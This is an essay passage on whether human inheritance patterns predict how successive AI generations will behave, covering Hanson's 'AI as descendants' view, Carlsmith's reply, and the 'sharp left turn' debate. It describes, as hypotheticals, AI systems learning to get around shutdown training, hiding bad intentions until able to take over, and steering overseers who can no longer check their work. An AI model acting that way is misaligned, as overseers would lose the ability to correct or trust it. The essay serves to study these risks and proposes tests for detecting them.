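The starting share has no effect on where the model settles. This conflicts with the idea of a basin, in which a good start matters most, because EleutherAI holds the rates constant. If a good first model reduced leakage in its heirs, and they reduced it further in theirs, the start would matter. Researchers therefore need to know whether the rates improve from one generation to the next.

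One way to find out is to test old models again with new methods. If a company's audit finds misbehavior in 2% of a model's tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3%, then 4%, then 4% again, the true figure is probably close to 4% and the original audit missed about half. Repeating this for several generations would show whether audits are keeping up with the models. Anthropic's published results already fit EleutherAI's prediction that newer audits find more misbehavior in the same model. But this method requires companies to keep old models, old tests and records of the models' work, and the results come late.

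Researchers also need something like the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each patient infects. If each uncooperative act in one generation leads to less than one in the next, a fault dies out unless leakage keeps adding new cases. To estimate this number, researchers could give a model a known fault, let it help train a successor, and measure how much of the fault remains after several handoffs. Faults the model doesn't detect in itself would be the most informative, since Gillen expects those to survive. Running many such chains side by side would also show whether failures are independent or tend to occur in every chain at once.

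The results might not carry over to later models, because an uncooperative system could discover a better way to spread its faults. A company's own record is an even weaker guide. EleutherAI ran its model with many combinations of plausible rates, and 35% of the runs ended well. In some runs, observed misbehavior was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much to AI development as people did, and 60% of those runs ended well. In the runs where it was higher, 29% did. A rise is therefore a useful warning, but every run that ended well could be matched with one that ended badly, and observed misbehavior in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

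## At what point does the human record stop predicting?

Robin Hanson doubts that the human record ever stops predicting how heirs behave. He regards AI systems as our next generation of descendants and expects them to treat us roughly as descendants have always treated their ancestors. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect the record to stop predicting abruptly, when an AI system becomes so capable that the values it learned earlier no longer guide it.

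### Are AI systems our descendants?

Hanson has made his case over several essays, and it runs roughly like this:

1. In the general theory of evolution, a descendant is something that resembles an earlier thing, exists because of it, and tends to produce more of the same. DNA is only one way for this to happen. Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that culture has long mattered more than DNA in human evolution.
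2. AI systems are inheriting our culture, and will pass it on when they build other AI systems. They are therefore our descendants in the literal sense.
3. Human values have always changed. According to *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, cultures change about as fast as technology and the economy, and Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our human descendants would then have very different values from ours even without AI.
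4. Descendants have always become powerful enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors, who made great sacrifices for them anyway, as he adds in *AI is Acceleration*.
5. People who fear AI but not their own great-grandchildren are therefore mostly afraid of change.

The definition in the first step is so broad that, as Hanson accepts, if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, they are technically your descendants. He considers them worthless descendants because they share so little with you and soon stop moving, whereas advanced AI could inherit a great deal from us and last indefinitely. Some of his readers replied that people love particular people, not descendants as such, and hope that human experience will continue. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's own descendants. But using contraception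 can also be a mistake in evolutionary terms, and people who use it don't usually feel that they have done anything wrong.

How far human values have drifted is also in dispute. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases two of Hanson's debates about it. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that people's practical values have changed a lot but that deeper ones, such as enjoying life, have not. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and see a lot of good in it. Hanson listed things the Greek would mind, including our neglect of his gods, disrespect for elders and promiscuity. We can't ask ancient people what they would think, so the size of the drift over such long periods remains a matter of judgement.

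### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that human values have changed dramatically, and he is willing to suppose that careful reflection caused little of that change. He also thinks we should feel uneasy about trying to control what our descendants value, whether they are human or AI.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's reassurance about AI under-argued. Hanson expects AI systems to have fairly human values because companies will design them to fill human jobs, and expects laws to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that a system can fit into the economy without sharing our values, and that laws may not protect people once AI systems hold most of the physical power. Fear of those who differ from us is also not always prejudice, since you would be right to worry if a neighbour who likes to murder people gained power.

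Carlsmith also draws the opposite conclusion from the third step. If human values would drift until the future contained nothing we consider worthwhile, that would be a reason to influence the values of future humans as well, and it wouldn't make AI any safer.

Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force us to be more like them. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost any heir is glad to have its values. A civilisation devoted to causing suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped it. He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they fully understood. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could convince him by argument that it was wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he thinks arguments have rarely changed people's values.

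Hanson's own statements suggest how he would answer. He told Grace that tighter control over our descendants' values seemed neither feasible nor fair. He also fears the consequences, because a civilisation that could prevent its descendants from changing would probably have to keep them in the solar system, and would slowly decay there. He told Mowshowitz that change won't outpace our ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were, which need not include any people. He added that we would still be adapting even if the economy doubled every year, instead of about every 15 years as it does now.

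He admits something similar about the law. In a future of rapid change without AI, he hopes that older minds could retire and live off their investments, but he calls this far from assured. He then asks his critics how sure they are that human descendants would spare them. The question is fair, but the danger from human heirs is no reason to think AI heirs are any safer.

Hanson avoids a point where the human record stops predicting, partly because he uses it to predict less. He uses it to predict that heirs will change their values and win their conflicts, which could well hold however large the gap in capability. To predict that heirs will also keep much of what their elders cared about, he relies on customers, employers and courts that reward human-like conduct. Those pressures weaken as AI systems replace the people who apply them.

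### Does ability outrun taught values?

Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point a system's abilities will begin to extend far beyond anything it was trained on, into fields such as physics, biology and psychology, but that its good conduct will not.

The mechanism depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. If a system has a false belief about how steel bends, its bridges will collapse, and it will have to correct the belief to succeed at almost anything involving steel. Many kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, which keep working in situations it has never met. Failure doesn't correct an unintended goal in the same way, because a system with such a goal can still build excellent bridges and use them to pursue it.

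Greater ability can also undermine a taught value. Soares imagines a company that trains a system to leave a video game whenever certain characters tell it to, as practice for accepting shutdown. The system passes every test. But almost any goal is harder for a system to achieve once it is switched off, and a system that becomes good enough at planning will notice this. It then has a reason to get around its training that it lacked, or at least hadn't seen, when it was weaker.

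In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the unfamiliar situations arise because people generate ideas, keep those that seem to work, and build on them, which gives them options that their ancestors never faced. An AI system that could do the same without supervision would keep creating situations that its training didn't cover. It could use experiments to check whether its new ideas were true, but not whether they were good.

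The main evidence is human evolution. Hunger and lust led our ancestors to reproduce well enough on the African savannah, but their descendants learned to make ice cream and condoms, which let people satisfy those drives without serving reproduction. Even people who understand evolution don't try to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about offspring. Byrnes remarks that if men cared directly about spreading their genes, they would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

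Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book and its online supplement. *A Closer Look at Before and After* compares testing an AI system to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town before giving him a country. He may behave well while the townspeople can still throw him out, but this reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a system into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could find a real opportunity, and developers need to know how the more capable system would behave.

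### The case against a sharp point

The most common objection is that evolution is a bad model of AI training. Developers can look ahead, explain what they want, and step in when something goes wrong, but evolution had no foresight, couldn't give instructions, and couldn't step in when our ancestors invented contraception. Byrnes, who expects something like the sharp turn, accepts much of this. He replaces evolution with an imagined designer, who represents the future programmers of AI. She makes human beings, leaves for 100,000 years, and is astonished when she comes back. People could supervise AI far more closely than that, as long as they could keep up with it.

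Some researchers think values should extend further than ability. It is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a deadly virus, but they are sure they don't want anyone to make one. An AI system that had learned such preferences could apply them to technologies that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that this works only if the system wants what people want, and not something that merely looks the same in familiar situations.

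Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the argument would apply to human descendants too. If nobody can predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it, we should also expect our grandchildren to kill us. He also doubts that our influence on AI systems must end early, since people might keep rewarding and correcting them for a long time. The best answer to his first point is that grandchildren share their grandparents' architecture, which limits how strangely they can extend a lesson.

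In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether a single moment will separate before from after. AI skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects bad values to cause increasingly large failures long before any system could take over the world. One reply in the discussion was that even if the change is gradual, failures eventually become too large for anyone to learn from.

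Another commenter described a case in which warnings would stop. In it, AI systems can hide bad intentions once their ability passes a level *X*, but can't take over until a much higher level, *Y*. Developers would learn from the failures of systems below *X*, then see nothing wrong between *X* and *Y*. Barak finds it unlikely that systems would hide their aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether deception becomes reliable earlier than other dangerous skills, which researchers can partly test.

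Soares gives good reason to expect some taught values to fail in unfamiliar situations, but weak evidence that they would all fail together. Evolution is a single case, and the change wasn't very sudden. Byrnes notes that people 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do. At 25 years per generation, about 4,000 generations passed before the contraceptive pill. AI systems might make similar progress much faster, but that is a prediction about the speed of invention, and the human case doesn't show whether it is right.

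Other mechanisms could fail at different points. There are five points where a growing gap seems most likely to remove something that human elders have relied on.

### When the elder can't check the work

The nearest human case is the daughter who interpreted for her father at the hospital and left out the risks. She could do this because she spoke the language so much better than he did. How far ahead an heir is in one skill matters more than how many skills the lead covers, except that when an heir is better than everyone at everything, there is nobody else to ask.

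Oversight usually weakens gradually, but an heir that behaves well only because it fears being caught could change its behavior suddenly. Planting mistakes in the work the elder checks, and counting how many the elder catches, would reveal the decline in oversight.

In some fields this point may never come. A proof-checking program can confirm a formal mathematical proof however clever its author is. Byrnes points out that law, military strategy and running a business have no comparable check.

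### When the elder can't judge the heir's reasoning about values

The imagined conversation with Aristotle about slavery is a human example, with us as the heirs. If we were vastly better at arguing than he was, he might agree with us whether or not we were right, so his agreement would be very weak evidence that we were, even though we would like to think he would agree because we are right.

This failure depends on how far the heir surpasses its elders in moral argument, so it could happen while the elders still led in other fields. It would probably come gradually and be hard to notice, because people who lose an argument they couldn't follow often feel they have learned something.

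One test would be to have the heir argue for the right answer to some elders and for the wrong answer to others. Suppose the elders accept 80% of its arguments for right answers and 70% of its arguments for wrong ones. If the heir is equally likely to argue for either, their acceptance raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. The test requires moral questions whose answers people already agree on, and the heir's skill on those might differ from its skill on contested ones.

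### When the elder has nothing the heir needs

The human record stops predicting when the elder has nothing the heir needs. This depends on the breadth of the heir's advantage, since an elder who is far behind in most things can still bargain with the one thing the heir lacks. The landless labourers of rural Sweden came close to this point, as they had no farm to exchange for care in old age.

Economists would add that someone who is worse at everything can still be useful. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. This argument depends on her time being scarce, and Hanson points out in *AI is Acceleration* that AI systems could multiply very quickly. He expects that once they can do nearly all human work, wages will fall to the cost of running an AI. That would be well below what a person needs to live on, so although the heir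 might still have work for people, they would need other income to survive.

The loss could be gradual, as machines take over one job after another, or it could happen in a day, as it did when a farmer signed away his land. A practical test is to ask what would stop working if all humans went on strike for a month, and whether AI systems could replace it within that month.

### When the heir can predict and steer the elder

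Parents often do this to small children. A father who wants his three-year-old in bed asks whether she would like to walk upstairs or be carried, and she is delighted to have the choice.

This requires a large lead in only one narrow skill, predicting and influencing particular people. A swindler may be no cleverer than the widow he cheats, and worse than her at most things. An AI system could therefore reach this point while people still outperformed it in many areas. The change would probably be gradual, but the elders might experience it as an improvement, because the heir's advice would seem more and more sensible.

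Researchers could detect the heir's influence by secretly instructing it to favor option A with a random half of a group of people and option B with the other half. If 70% of the first half pick A and only 30% of the second half do, the heir's preference has changed the decision of about 40% of the people. A good adviser should change people's decisions too, so a large effect would be worrying if the two options are equally good, or if people have strong reasons to reject one of them.

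### When the heir's concepts outgrow the lesson

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could teach their students that a patient was dead once the heart and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting such patients as dead. Younger doctors may still have shared their teachers' respect for life, but they could no longer tell from the old lesson which patients were owed that respect.

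Byrnes imagines a designer who made human beings to spread their genes and returns to find that they have replaced their DNA with a similar molecule that never causes cancer. She might be pleased or appalled, and her original design doesn't show which, because she had never considered the question. Hanson raised the same difficulty with Grace by asking what a lover of hip hop wants to survive. It could be the songs, the genre, music in general, or anything complex and expressive that people enjoy. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop.

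A larger lead in a particular field makes such discoveries more likely, and a lead in more fields increases the number of values they affect. This kind of failure can be sudden, since one invention may be enough to cause it. The warning sign is that definitions that used to cover the same cases begin to cover different ones. Developers could look for this by giving an old model and its successor the same list of strange cases and checking where their classifications begin to differ.

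### One breaking point or several?

These five failures have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them all at the same capability gap. How they affect a particular value depends on how its supports combine.

A son may be honest with his father about money because his father would catch him, because he hopes to inherit the house, and because he would be ashamed to lie. If each of these reasons is enough on its own, he stays honest until the last one disappears. But to correct his son's bad investments, the father has to understand the accounts, know what he wants, and have a son who will listen. He can no longer correct them once any one of these conditions fails.

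Ordinary decency towards elders is more like the first case, and elders' control over their heirs is more like the second. As the gap grows, people will therefore probably lose the ability to correct AI systems before those systems lose whatever goodwill they have. If the systems have no goodwill to begin with, losing that ability is enough to leave people unprotected.

One of these failures can also hide another. An heir that can steer its elders can persuade them that they are still checking its work properly. Steering may come early because it needs only one skill, so people who wait for obvious signs of the other failures could miss them.

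How fast the gap grows determines whether people see one breaking point or several. Suppose the five failures occur when the heir leads people by 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 points on some scale of ability. If each handoff adds 50 points to that lead, people will meet a new failure every second handoff and have some time to respond. If one handoff adds 500 points, they will meet all five at once, which will look just like the sharp turn that Soares predicts. That difference in time to respond is a large part of the case for increasing ability in small steps.

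### Beyond the range of past cases

Several rules can fit the same record and still disagree completely outside it. Imagine that 80% of children with no lead over their parents keep the family religion. One possible rule is that a lead in ability makes no difference. Another is that it makes no difference until the lead gets close to 70 IQ points, when most children drop the religion:

| Child's lead over the parent | No effect | Sharp drop near 70 points |
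|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 80% |
| 30 points | 80% | 79.5% |
| 50 points | 80% | 74% |
| 70 points | 80% | 40% |
| 100 points | 80% | 2% |

To tell these rules apart using children with a 30-point lead, researchers would need nearly 50,000 such children and the same number with no lead. Only about 3% of children have a lead that large, so researchers would have to test more than 1.5 million families. Even then, a difference of half a point could easily come from something else, such as the friends that more able children make. Even a long and consistent human record therefore can't rule out a sudden failure at leads slightly larger than those it covers.

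Confidence gained inside the range can make matters worse. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 post, describes how France applied the lessons of the First World War in the 1930s by building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have served it very well in 1914. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through, giving the French time to respond. In 1940 the Germans came through quickly, and France fell.

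Extrapolation is safer when people understand the mechanism. Newton's laws came from observing falling objects and planets, and engineers later used them to send spacecraft where nothing had gone before. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these laws fail close to the speed of light, and that the only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. That is a good reason to study the odd cases in the human record, such as the few children who far outstrip their parents. But Newton's laws also held far beyond the cases that first supported them. If affection between parents and children depends on something equally general, it might survive a much larger gap in ability than any family has seen.

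A lack of precedent therefore leaves the outcome uncertain but doesn't by itself make failure likely. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions some failed predictions of catastrophe, including Malthus's warnings about population, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. It adds that someone can be wrong repeatedly and still be right the next time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most problems are best left until they appear in some substantial form, and that treating one as an exception requires an argument. The five failures supply such arguments, but some are stronger than others. There is experimental evidence for the loss of oversight, whereas the idea that an heir's concepts will outgrow its lessons rests mainly on analogies.

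The newest part of a project is also not always the most dangerous in practice. NASA's Viking 1 lander, which the post on irretrievability also describes, was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years. Then in November 1982 engineers sent it a software update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.
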